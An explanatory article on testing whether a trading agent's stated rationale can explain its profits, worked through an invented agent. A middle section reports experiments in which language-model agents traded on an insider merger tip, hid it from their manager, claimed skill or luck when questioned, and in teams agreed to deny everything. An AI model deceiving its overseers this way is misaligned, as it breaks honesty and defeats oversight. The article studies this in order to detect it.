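# Testing a Trading Agent's Stated Rationale Against Its Profits

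## What the check compares, and why profits count as separate evidence

A trading agent is a person or computer program that buys and sells financial assets, usually with somebody else's money. Banks, funds and brokers often want to know why an agent made a trade. The agent might answer that the company's last filing showed orders growing and the share price had not caught up. That reason, together with the public information the agent says it used, is its stated thesis. Agents that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) can write such reasons fluently and in any quantity. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that thousands of these agents already trade with their users' money. Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee have asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),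 the federal securities regulator, how the agency views AI agents on brokerage platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

The agent's stated thesis may be false, and a closer reading cannot show whether it is, because the agent produces both the explanation and the decision. Profits are separate evidence because they depend on prices that the agent cannot change by rewriting its explanation. Other traders set the price at which it buys, later events move the price at which it sells, and the broker's ledger records both. An examiner can therefore work out how much someone could make by trading as the agent says it does, and compare that with what the agent made. If the agent made far more, and chance cannot account for the difference, then either the statement leaves something out or the agent is better at its job than the examiner supposed.

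An agent's edge is the amount by which its results beat those expected from the market price or another named benchmark. The check compares the edge the agent earned with its explainable edge, the largest edge its stated thesis could plausibly have produced. The examiner fixes the explainable edge before looking at the results. An earned edge well above the explainable edge leads to a flag, which is a decision that the agent's results warrant investigation, not a finding of wrongdoing.

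*Informed Trading and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) gives the standard economic explanation of why profits carry information about what a trader knew. Professional dealers offer to buy at one price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the offer). A trader with no special knowledge buys at the offer and sells at the bid, and so loses, on average, half the gap on each transaction. Dealers lose money to traders who know something the price does not reflect, and they set the gap wide enough to recover those losses from everyone else. A trader who keeps beating the price has therefore either been lucky or had such knowledge.

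Profits are not fully independent of the agent's statement, because the agent still chooses its trades. If it can also choose which trades the examiner sees, the record is very weak evidence, so the check needs the whole ledger, including losses. Even then, the absence of a large edge does not confirm the stated rationale, since an agent could trade on a tip and lose money, or deliberately make only a little.

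### Informed trading and insider trading

Informed trading means trading on better information than the price reflects. Fox and colleagues trace such information to four sources. A hedge fund may analyse public facts better than its rivals, and a high-speed trader may react to an announcement before the price adjusts. Information may also leak from inside the company whose shares are trading, or from another institution, such as a company planning a takeover or its law firm. Trading on better analysis or faster reactions is legal, though Fox and colleagues think the race to trade on fresh announcements does society no good.

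Leaks can give a trader material non-public information, which is information not yet public that would move the price if traders knew it. Trading on it is not automatically a crime. The SEC's *Insider Trading* page describes illegal insider trading as trading on such information in breach of a fiduciary duty or another relationship of trust, and includes trading by people who receive tips. The SEC has brought cases against company directors and their friends, and against employees of printing firms who saw confidential documents at work. Whether there is a breach can decide whether a trade is legal. Under US law, as Fox and colleagues describe it, a trader may use the secrets of an institution other than the share's issuer if that institution has given permission. But Rule 14e-3, cited by the law firm Willkie, prohibits trading while in possession of material non-public information about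 a tender offer (a public bid for a company's shares), even if the trader owed no one a duty.

Two agents could make the same trades at the same prices and earn the same profits, even if only one had permission to use the information. Profits can therefore be evidence of informed trading, but other evidence is needed to show insider trading, in the sense of trading on material non-public information in breach of a legal duty. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) explain in *Needles in a haystack* that the authorities must prove that a defendant had access to the information and used it, while the defendant can plausibly credit the gains to skill, luck or public information. By their count, the SEC prosecuted only 34 insider-trading cases in 2024.

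### When the stated reason is false

It is hard to know whether a human trader's stated thesis is false, because nobody can list everything the trader saw, but experimenters can do this for a language model in a simulation. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The model received an insider tip about a merger, bought the shares, and left out the tip when it had to report the trade to its manager. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, stresses that the prompt did not directly tell the model to lie and that the result depended on the framing, since instructions that discouraged insider trading substantially changed how often the model made the trade.

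In October 2026, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reused the setting in *When Agents Collude* with seven older open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In every run, the public evidence supported a recommendation to hold the stock, while an internal source told the agent about an imminent merger. The researchers varied the instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and the pressure on the agent, such as a threat to shut down the firm or a high chance of detection. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone.

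Those agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and 90.8% of their reports on those trades hid or misrepresented the tip's role. When Amy then asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger, it kept to its story in 96.5% of the cases where it had already deceived her. Multiplying these rates gives sustained deception in 31.0% of all runs, ranging from 7% under the ethical instructions to 60% under the ruthless ones. An automated judge classified the runs, and a person who independently labelled 700 of them agreed with it on every judgement, so the judge's errors probably had little effect on the rates. The rates apply to these models and prompts and don't measure how often deployed agents do this.

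In one transcript, a small Llama model bought the shares because of the tip, then decided in its private reasoning to present the purchase as an opportunity found through additional analysis. It reported to Amy, "Further market analysis revealed an unexpected shift in Linear Group's fundamentals". When she asked about foreknowledge, the model replied that "we were just lucky". Its two explanations, skill and then luck, are both among the defences that Jaeger and colleagues list for human defendants.

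Asking a second agent may not help. Onyame and colleagues also tested teams of three agents, which traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs. In one of those runs, the agents privately agreed to deny everything, then gave Amy matching accounts.

Shkolnikov's paper gives reasons for caution about calling all this lying. The experiment supplied the role, the objective and the pressure, so it does not show that the model came up with a deceptive aim of its own. A model's later explanation may also be a rationalisation. Shkolnikov told two newer models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because they had made no choice until the question forced one, and their explanations then followed whichever answer they had given. However, both models leaned more towards concealing the tip when the manager did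 not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for one and 13 for the other. The effect shrank to 8 points and 1 point under negatively worded questions, so I would not put much weight on its size.

The check's arithmetic is the same whether a false reason is a lie or a rationalisation, but it matters when the agent gives the reason. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns of "ex post rationalization" when language models narrate their trades, and recommends tying each narrative to logs that nobody can alter, so that an auditor can replay the moment and see whether the market was as the agent described it. This is sensible advice, but while a log can prove that a filing reached the agent before the trade, it cannot prove that the agent traded because of it.

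Stated reasons can also mislead the people or models who review them. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had four language models audit simulated orders, including 128 that broke a trading constraint. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. It wrongly approved 19 when it also saw the trader's rationale, and 2 when it saw the rationale but was explicitly told to check the order. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, so it may not apply to other auditors. Still, an examiner loses nothing by looking at the numbers before reading the rationale.

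### What could produce a large edge

We can't tell much from the profit on a single trade, because a lucky buyer and a buyer acting on a tip make the same money if they buy the same shares on the same morning. Over many trades, the five possible explanations become easier to tell apart.

Luck is the most obvious factor, and its effect is larger than people tend to expect. In Wang's benchmark, the returns of two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

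Most stated theses claim unusual skill with public information. Such skill exists, but the claim needs support. Wang ran six small to mid-size models 91 times and found no run with a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would give. Stronger models, or agents with better data, might do better. The agents did buy the stocks with the most positive news, but in tests on two of the models, they earned as much with the headlines removed. An agent can therefore describe its method accurately and still be wrong about where its profits come from.

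Speed is the advantage of the trader who reads the same announcement as everybody else and gets an order in sooner.

Memory of past outcomes is specific to trained models, and it matters when an agent trades on historical data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model got the direction right in 75% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 53%. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69 (1 would mean a perfect ordering, 0 no relation). For windows after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

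An AI agent may also trade on non-public information, and it may not need a tipster if its operator has connected it to a mailbox or database that holds something confidential. Wang's benchmark gives a sense of what early knowledge is worth. It tested a simple rule that bought after good headlines and sold short after bad ones. When the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. close on news that came out later that evening, and it earned 1.03% per trade on those headlines. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.083%.

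Profits alone can directly reject only luck, because one can calculate how often a trader with no edge would do this well. The other four explanations all predict a large edge, so finding one doesn't distinguish between them. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) asks the same limited question about prediction markets, namely what fraction of accounts with enough trades can be distinguished from luck. To go further, an examiner has to use the explainable edge to set an upper limit on skill, and then look at evidence beyond the total profit, such as timing and access.

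### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

To illustrate the statistics, suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, and somebody suspects that it is biased towards heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the chance that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

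Suppose the examiner calls a coin biased whenever it gives at least 15 heads in 20 tosses, and the next coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The examiner will detect the bias only about 42% of the time. This probability of detecting an edge of a given size is called the test's power, and it increases greatly with more tosses. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 61 heads, the examiner will wrongly call a fair coin biased about 1.8% of the time and correctly call the 70% coin biased about 98% of the time.

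The strength of the evidence depends on the null hypothesis. If the coin's owner had said in advance that it lands heads 60% of the time, 15 heads in 20 flips would not be surprising, because such a coin does at least that well about 12.6% of the time. Similarly, a trading agent that claims skill with public information already claims some edge, so showing that its edge is above zero would only confirm what it said. The null hypothesis for the check is therefore that the agent's true edge is no larger than the explainable edge.

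### The invented agent

The running example is an invented agent that trades shares and says it reads public filings and news. Its results are abnormal returns, meaning the part of a return left after subtracting what the market, or a model of normal returns, predicts for the same period. If a share rises 4% in a week when the market's movement would predict 1.5%, the abnormal return is 2.5%. Without this step, almost any trader would look skilled in a rising market. The 56 large companies in Wang's benchmark, held in equal amounts with no agent picking among them, returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index. The list did better because it consisted of companies that went on to stay large.

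The agent's ledger holds 340 trades, and a trade counts as won if its abnormal return was above zero.

| Trades | Number | Won | Win rate | Mean abnormal return per trade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before earnings announcements | 140 | 98 | 70% | 2.5% | 8% |
| All others | 200 | 104 | 52% | – | – |

The standard deviation measures how widely the returns on individual trades scatter around their mean. The scatter here is wide, since a trade one standard deviation below the mean lost 5.5% and one the same distance above it gained 10.5%.

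The agent gives the same thesis for both groups of trades. The difference between 70% and 52% looks odd, because someone who reads filings well should do so all year. But a skilled and honest reader might produce a similar difference, because a good forecast from public filings makes money on the days when earnings are announced.

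## Setting the largest edge the stated thesis could explain

The examiner has to decide how large a profit skilled reading of public filings could explain. Without that limit, a rationale such as "careful analysis of public filings" is consistent with any profit.

To estimate the explainable edge, the examiner usually needs a more exact thesis than the agent first gave. It should specify which shares the agent chooses among, which documents it reads, when it trades and how long it holds, because each of these affects what a reader of public information could earn. The examiner then estimates the edge in the same units as the ledger, such as a win rate and an average abnormal return per trade. The estimate has to be a ceiling, because about half of honest agents of this kind would exceed their typical result.

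People who have already seen the profits can easily convince themselves that the ceiling belongs just below them. Before testing whether language models could trade on company news, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, recorded a cryptographic hash of their plan (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file). They kept the test period's results locked until the hash was recorded. An examiner can likewise record a hash of the ceiling before unlocking the ledger.

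The estimate can start from market prices, what others have earned with similar data, copies of the agent, or the agent's own forecasts.

### Taking the market price as fair

The simplest ceiling is an edge of zero. If the price already reflects all public information, an agent trading on that information should earn no abnormal return and win about half the time. In a prediction market, where contracts pay $1 if an event happens, an agent that buys at 70 cents should win 70% of the time. This ceiling requires only price data, and nobody can adjust it to suit the case.

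Dehkordi and colleagues' results suggest that the largest edge that reading the news could explain is close to zero for large US companies. They gave several models the news about S&P 500 companies published between the previous close and 9:15 a.m., and asked how each share would perform. From January to July 2026, the forecasts of three commercial models had a daily rank correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price move from the previous close to the open, but about zero with the move from the open to the close. The price had already moved by the time a reader of the news could buy at the open. None of the researchers' pre-specified trading strategies held up after they corrected for trading costs and the number of variants they had tried.

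Even the overnight correlation is small. If forecasts and price moves both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of ρ means the forecast gets the direction right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For a correlation of 0.077, that is about 52.5%.

A ceiling of zero would eventually flag every persistently profitable account, including those that are simply good at forecasting. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of 1.7 million prediction-market accounts earn profits persistently.

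Prices can also be slightly wrong in ways that reward people with no skill. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied about 300 contracts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, that paid out if a company's earnings beat the analysts' consensus forecast. A day before the announcements, the average price was 71 cents, but 74% of the contracts paid out. The gap could be due to chance, but someone who bought every contract at those prices without doing any research would have made about 4%.

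### Using what others have earned from public data

An examiner who wants to allow for skill can look up what researchers have earned with the same kind of data. The largest figures come from Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, who studied how much more fund managers could have earned from public data in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025). They built an "AI analyst" and let it adjust the portfolios of roughly 3,300 actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, 2025).

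The AI analyst was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts shares by a series of simple questions about the data. The model used 170 public variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of earnings calls. The researchers first trained it on data from 1980 to 1990, then retrained it every year on all the data up to that point, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025).

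Each quarter, the model sorted shares into ten groups by predicted performance. It swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar shares with better prospects, and sold the worst ones to buy an index fund. The trades had to preserve features such as the fund's risk level and number of holdings. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result and reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings before repeating the process. On average, the model changed about half of the holdings each time.

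The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million per fund per quarter. The AI analyst added $17.1 million to that, and it beat 93% of the managers over the life of their funds. DeHaan and his colleagues found this so implausible that they spent a year looking for a mistake. The model mostly used simple variables, such as a company's size and the dollar volume of trading in its shares, but combined them in complex ways.

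These gains set a high upper limit on the edge, partly because the study benefited from hindsight. The model never saw future data, but its designers applied a modern method to the markets of 1990, when no competitor had anything similar. DeHaan told McKenna, in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager*, that the study was a thought experiment and that things would be different once everybody used such a tool. The dollar figure is also hard to convert into an edge per trade, because much of the improvement came from reducing risk. When the researchers let the model build whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds.

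Researchers also use hindsight when they try many versions of a strategy and report the best. To measure how much this matters, Dehkordi and colleagues deliberately picked conditions under which trading would have worked in the second half of 2025, with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns, and anything above 2 is very good.) All of them failed on the 2026 data. The correlation between their own specially trained model and the day's price moves fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the test. A ceiling taken from a backtest will therefore often be too high, which makes it less likely that honest agents are wrongly flagged but allows some dishonest ones to go undetected.

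Live forecasts avoid most of this problem. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had a leading AI model search the web every night from April 2025 to January 2026 and score each company in the Russell 1000 index. They calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-scoring shares at the next morning's open and selling them a day later. After adjusting for exposure to the market and to common investment styles, they found an abnormal return of 0.184% a day, about two and a half times its standard error (a t-statistic of 2.46). The portfolio gained about 50% over the nine months, compared with 26% for the index.

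Dehkordi and colleagues found nothing left to earn after the open, but they measured the average relationship across all companies with important news. In Chen and Pu's data, the correlation between score and next-day return across all shares was also zero to two decimal places. The profit came only from the very top of the ranking, and it shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more shares. An agent that trades only on its strongest views could have an edge that an average would hide, so the examiner should compare it with other traders' top picks. I would still treat 0.184% as generous, because nine months is a short period and the choice of 20 shares may have been lucky.

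Trading costs reduce what a strategy can earn. Dehkordi and colleagues cite Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that ChatGPT's reading of overnight headlines predicted a small further drift between the open and the close, but that a cost of 0.20% for buying and selling made trading on it unprofitable. Chen and Pu traded very liquid shares and put their costs at less than a tenth of the abnormal return. The examiner mainly has to treat costs consistently. If the ledger shows returns after costs, the ceiling should also be after costs. Otherwise, an agent could earn more than its thesis allows and still pass.

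*Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) measures how closely a mutual fund's portfolio changes follow the signals that a neural network produces from public data. An examiner could usefully apply the same test to a trading agent. If the agent's trades follow such signals, the published returns on those signals are a sensible benchmark for the agent. If they don't, the examiner may have picked the wrong strategy for comparison.

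### Predicting earnings and predicting prices

An agent that trades before earnings announcements might point out that earnings are quite predictable. The March 2026 version of Gómez-Cram and colleagues' paper reports that the Polymarket price on the day before an announcement pointed to the right outcome in 77% of cases (Gómez-Cram's own summary gives 78%), compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. That accuracy does not imply that an agent that reads public information well could win 77% of its trades.

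Most companies beat the consensus, partly because analysts tend to set it low. In this sample 74% did, so always guessing "beat" would have been almost as accurate as the market and more accurate than the analysts. The comparison is also a little unfair to the analysts, who don't forecast beats directly. The researchers treated a forecast raised after the contract opened as a prediction of a beat, and they had only 171 such cases, compared with 294 for the market.

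A trader in the shares makes money only if the price moves, and the price already reflects the earnings beat that everybody expects. Investors also react to other parts of the announcement, such as revenue and the company's outlook. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that the earnings surprise explained only 3.6% of the variation in share returns on announcement when measured against analysts' forecasts, and 4.0% when measured against the prediction market. The two measures together explained 5.8%.

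These results can be used to estimate how much a trader could gain by knowing the outcome in advance. In their data, each percentage point of surprise went with a move of about 0.05% in the share price. If the market puts the chance of a beat at 71%, a beat is a surprise of 29 points and implies a rise of about 1.5%, while a miss is a surprise of 71 points and implies a fall of about 3.6%. A trader who knew every outcome, bought before the beats and sold short before the misses would have gained about 2% per company on average, though the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 3%. This calculation ignores the regression's intercept, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

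An explained share of 4.0% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. By the formula given earlier, a trader with that correlation gets the direction right about 56% of the time. So even someone who knew for certain whether each company would beat the forecast would have lost money on about 44% of trades. Someone who had read the whole announcement would do better, because it contains much more than the earnings figure.

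### Running copies of the agent on its logged inputs

Published returns come from other people's strategies. If the agent is a computer program, the examiner can instead rerun it with only public information and see what it would have earned.

This method requires the operator to have saved everything the agent read, the time each item became public, and the exact version of the model and its instructions. The examiner removes anything that was not public at the time, runs many independent copies of the agent on the rest, and calculates what each copy's trades would have returned at the prices then available. The ceiling on the edge the thesis could explain could be the return that only one copy in twenty exceeds. Because the copies trade in the same weeks as the agent did, any luck that would have helped every reader of those documents also raises the ceiling.

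I think this is the best of the four methods when the records allow it, because it measures how skilled this particular agent is, but it has several weaknesses.

The records have to include the documents themselves, because web pages and search results change. Chen and Pu stress that nobody can recreate their experiment, because the information their model found on a given night is no longer available.

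The examiner also needs many copies, because language models give different answers to the same question. Chen and Pu asked their model roughly 350 times about each of 30 shares. When they randomly split the answers for the same share and day into two halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.94. But the single answers used in their main study had a correlation of only 0.63 with the averages. One rerun could therefore differ a lot from the agent's original decision even if nothing was wrong.

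If the examiner uses a newer model, its memory of past outcomes can inflate the results. Removing company names does not solve this. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves, then asked the commercial models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. The models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. The copies should therefore run on the original model, and only on trades made after its training data ends.

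A tip can affect which public documents the agent reads, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Suppose an agent hears about a takeover, looks up the target company and downloads its last five filings. All five are public, and a copy given only those filings might well buy the shares. To avoid this, the examiner should give the copies the full list of companies and let them decide which to research. Even then, the result shows only what the public information could have produced. To investigate what caused the trade, the examiner can separately alter the inputs and see whether the agent's decisions change.

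### Using the probabilities the agent stated

Some agents state a probability of winning before each trade. If an agent gives each of 50 trades a 60% chance of winning, it expects to win about 30. If it wins 40, it has beaten its own forecast, and its operator has little reason to object that the examiner set the standard too low. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values to test stated probabilities, and their tests remain valid however often the examiner checks the results.

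This works well against an agent that trades on a tip but states only the modest confidence that its public reasons would justify. It fails if the agent's stated confidence already reflects the tip. An agent that says 90% and wins 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the examiner must still explain how public filings could justify that much confidence. Agents can also be overconfident without being dishonest, as Dehkordi and colleagues found with the commercial models, and overconfidence raises the ceiling. The examiner should therefore use the stated probabilities only to lower a ceiling obtained in another way.

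The probability must also refer to the event that determines whether the trade makes money. An 80% chance that earnings will beat the forecast does not mean an 80% chance that the shares will rise.

### Why an old ceiling flags honest agents

How much a trader can earn from public information depends on how well the available tools can analyze it. In DeHaan and colleagues' results, human managers made $2.8 million a quarter, while a fund using the AI analyst made about $20 million, seven times as much, without any private information. An examiner who took the human managers' figure as the limit of skill would have underestimated how much profit public information could explain.

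The same thing can happen between generations of AI models. Evidence Investor describes a news-based strategy whose returns fell when researchers replaced a seven-billion-parameter language model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. After largely ruling out hindsight, they attributed the drop to the smaller model's capacity. The small and mid-size models in Wang's benchmark had no detectable edge, but a ceiling of zero based on them could be too low for a stronger model.

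Suppose an honest agent can win 55% of its trades by reading public documents, but the examiner assumes this method can win only 50% because older agents could do no better. Over 400 trades, with a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of agents with no skill, the examiner flags any agent that wins at least 217. The honest agent would be wrongly flagged about 64% of the time.

The ceiling can also fall. Noh told Walsh that much of the AI analyst's advantage would disappear if every investor used it, and researchers have found that returns on trading strategies tend to shrink after publication. The examiner should therefore use evidence from the period when the agent traded and from models about as capable as the one it used, as a replay does automatically.

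### The strategy Madoff said he used

Bernard Madoff's fund is the best-known case of returns that the stated strategy could not have produced. Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", which involves buying a basket of large US shares, buying put options to limit the loss if the market falls, and selling call options to pay for the puts. Selling the calls gives up any gain if the market rises beyond a certain point. Share and option prices are public, so anyone can estimate what this strategy earns.

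Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, did so for the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008. Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested with Madoff, reported an average return of 10.59% a year. Bernard and Boyle simulated an investor who held the S&P 500 index and each month bought a put 5% below the current level and sold a call 5% above it. This investor earned 11.68% a year, so Madoff's average return looked plausible. But his volatility was implausibly low, at 2.45% a year compared with 10.72% in the simulation, which gave him a Sharpe ratio of 2.47 against 0.66. An examiner who had set a ceiling only for the average return would have found nothing wrong at this stage.

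The simulation overstated the strategy's return because Bernard and Boyle had priced both options at the same expected volatility. In practice, puts of this kind cost relatively more and calls bring in less. Correcting this lowered the simulated return by about 5 percentage points a year, so the strategy could not explain Madoff's average return either. The original estimate of the ceiling was far too high, but the gap in the Sharpe ratio was so large that the error did not change the conclusion.

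Madoff could have used different options from those in the simulation. *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata* reports that Riskdata, a risk-analysis firm, tested other versions of the strategy by varying the level and maturity of the options and how often the investor replaced them. None of the combinations reproduced the reported returns.

This analysis was possible at the time. Harry Markopolos, who worked at a firm with a similar product, sent his own version to the SEC in 2001. He compared Madoff's results with those of a public fund that used a similar method. That fund had earned 10.27% a year from 1993 to 1999, while Madoff reported 15.62%. Markopolos also pointed out that Madoff had reported only 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26, and that there were not enough index options to hedge a fund of that size.

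Markopolos offered three explanations for Madoff's returns. Madoff might be extremely talented or lucky, the returns might be real but come from something other than the advertised strategy, or the fund might be a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. The obvious candidate for another source of returns was Madoff's brokerage business, which could see customers' orders before they reached the market. Markopolos also estimated that this advance knowledge was worth 3 cents on a $46 share if it lasted one minute and 12 cents if it lasted fifteen.

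Madoff's fund was a Ponzi scheme with invented returns. But a mismatch between strategy and results is just as consistent with misuse of customers' orders, and the SEC's staff spent time on that wrong explanation. According to Cooley's *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled*, one team looked for trading ahead of customers because, its supervisor said, "that was the area of expertise for my crew". The SEC never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place. When an agent's profits exceed its ceiling, an examiner should make that check before considering more complicated explanations.

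### A ceiling for the invented agent

The relevant evidence for the invented agent is what capable AI models have earned from public filings and news in recent markets.

| Evidence | Win rate | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Market price is fair | 50% | 0% |
| Overnight news, Dehkordi and colleagues | about 52.5% before the open, 50% after | none after the open |
| Top 20 shares, Chen and Pu | – | 0.184% a day |
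| Knowing every earnings beat, estimated from Gómez-Cram and colleagues | about 56% | about 2% per trade |
| **Ceiling for the invented agent** | **55%** | **0.5% per trade** |

The ceiling of 0.5% per trade is about what an agent would make in nearly three days if it matched the return on Chen and Pu's best shares. It is also a quarter of the estimated value of knowing every earnings outcome in advance, which seems generous for an agent that must infer the outcome from old filings.

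A win rate of 55% would require a correlation of about 0.16 between the agent's forecasts and later price moves. That is twice the correlation Dehkordi and colleagues found for the overnight move, and a reader of the news could not have captured most of that move. A 55% win rate is also close to the 56% for a trader who knew every beat in advance.

The win-rate limit is the more lenient of the two. If returns scatter symmetrically with a standard deviation of 8%, an average return of 0.5% corresponds to winning only about 52.5% of trades. The limit is deliberately set higher than that because an agent with no edge can raise its win rate by selling winning positions quickly and holding losing ones.

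Both limits apply to all 340 trades, since the agent gave the same thesis for all of them. Using the same limits throughout probably favours the agent on trades away from earnings announcements, because the little signal that Dehkordi and colleagues' own model retained in 2026 was concentrated on earnings days. If the operator's records are good enough for a replay, the replay's result should replace these figures, provided the examiner runs it before opening the ledger.

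## Measuring returns earned before announcements

The ceiling of 0.5% per trade is useful only if the examiner measures the agent's earnings in the same way. Economists' standard method for this is the event study, which measures how a share moved around a piece of news and subtracts the move expected without the news. Regulators use event studies to look for leaks before takeovers, and with a few changes the method also works on a single account's ledger.

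### The event study, step by step

The examiner first determines what time the news became public. A date is not precise enough, as the evening headlines in Wang's benchmark showed. If the recorded time is an hour too late, an agent that read the press release and bought ten minutes later will seem to have had foreknowledge, while a time that is too early will make trading on a tip look like a quick reaction.

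News may become public before the company announces it. Suppose a newspaper reveals takeover talks on Monday and the company confirms them on Wednesday. If the share price rises on Tuesday, the rise is a response to public news, so the examiner should use the time of the newspaper's report as the announcement time.

The next step is to estimate the share's normal return from a quiet period before the news, called the estimation window. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, uses a 60-day window that ends 11 days before the announcement, as Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024) explain in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*. The gap keeps most leaks out of the estimate. There are several ways to calculate the expected return E(rₜ) in period t:

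- **Constant mean:** E(rₜ) = the share's average return in the estimation window
- **Market model:** E(rₜ) = α + β × Mₜ
- **Capital asset pricing model:** E(rₜ) = Fₜ + β × (Mₜ − Fₜ)

Here Mₜ is the market's return, Fₜ is the risk-free rate, β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the part of the share's average return that the market's movements don't explain. In the market model, both α and β are estimated by a regression on the estimation window.

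The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) adds up the abnormal returns (ARₜ) over the event window, the short period around or before the announcement:

ARₜ = rₜ − E(rₜ)

CAR = the sum of ARₜ over the event window

For example, a share might have an α of 0.02% a day and a β of 1.2. In the two days before a takeover bid, the market rises 0.5% and then falls 0.3%, while the share rises 2.1% and then 1.4%. The market model predicts returns of 0.62% for the first day and −0.34% for the second. The abnormal returns are therefore 1.48% and 1.74%, which add up to a cumulative abnormal return of 3.22%.

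To judge whether 3.22% is unusual, the examiner calculates the same figure for every two-day period in the estimation window. Under the FCA's traditional rule, the movement is abnormal if it exceeds the 90th percentile of those figures. About one in ten announcements that did not leak will therefore look abnormal by chance.

A leak is easier to detect in a short event window because returns vary less over fewer days. If a share's daily returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation is 2.8% over two days and 6.3% over ten. A leak that moves the price by 4% would stand out over two days but not over ten. But a two-day window misses anyone who bought the week before. Rahimi and colleagues tried windows of three and five days, which changed the annual figures but gave broadly the same trend.

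The choice of model for expected returns made almost no difference to the FCA's results. More than 65% of the takeover targets were worth less than £200 million, and many of their shares traded too rarely to follow the market closely. The market model works better for the large, heavily traded companies that the invented agent might buy.

### From the share to the account

An event study measures how a share's price moved, regardless of whether a particular agent profited. An agent that buys on the last afternoon before a takeover bid misses the rise earlier that week but profits from the jump when the bid becomes public. A study of leaks leaves out that jump because its window closes just before the announcement.

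For an account, the examiner should therefore start from the agent's own entry price and continue past the announcement. The abnormal return on trade i is

aᵢ = dᵢ × [(exit price ÷ entry price − 1) − expected return over the same period]

where dᵢ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a short sale. If the agent still holds the position, the examiner needs a cut-off chosen in advance, such as five trading days after the announcement. Choosing it afterwards would make it easy to pick the day on which the agent looks most or least suspicious.

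The examiner has to decide how much weight to give each trade. A simple average treats a $10,000 position and a $500,000 position alike. Suppose an agent loses 1% on each of nine $10,000 positions and gains 12% on one of $500,000. Its simple average return is 0.3%, but its average weighted by money is about 10%. The weighted average is more useful to the examiner, because someone with a good tip has a reason to bet more on it.

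The weighted figure is also much less reliable because it depends almost entirely on one trade. A common measure of this is the effective number of trades, (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the size of each position. Here it is about 1.4, although the ledger lists ten trades. It makes sense to report both averages and to base the formal test on the simple one unless the examiner specified the weights beforehand.

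Several orders before the same announcement should count as one trade, because the same news determines all their outcomes. Otherwise, an agent that split one correct trade into twenty orders could appear to have been right twenty times.

### The invented agent's returns

The invented agent made 140 trades before earnings announcements, with a simple average abnormal return of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 8%. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be from the agent's true edge by luck, is 8% ÷ √140, or about 0.68%. The test statistic is the gap between the average and the ceiling, divided by the standard error:

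t = (2.5% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.68% ≈ 3.0

If the agent's true edge were exactly 0.5%, it would do this well about once in 550 times. If the examiner had allowed no edge, t would be about 3.7, which corresponds to odds of about 1 in 6,000. The 0.5% ceiling makes the evidence roughly ten times weaker, but 1 in 550 is the relevant figure because the agent already claims some skill.

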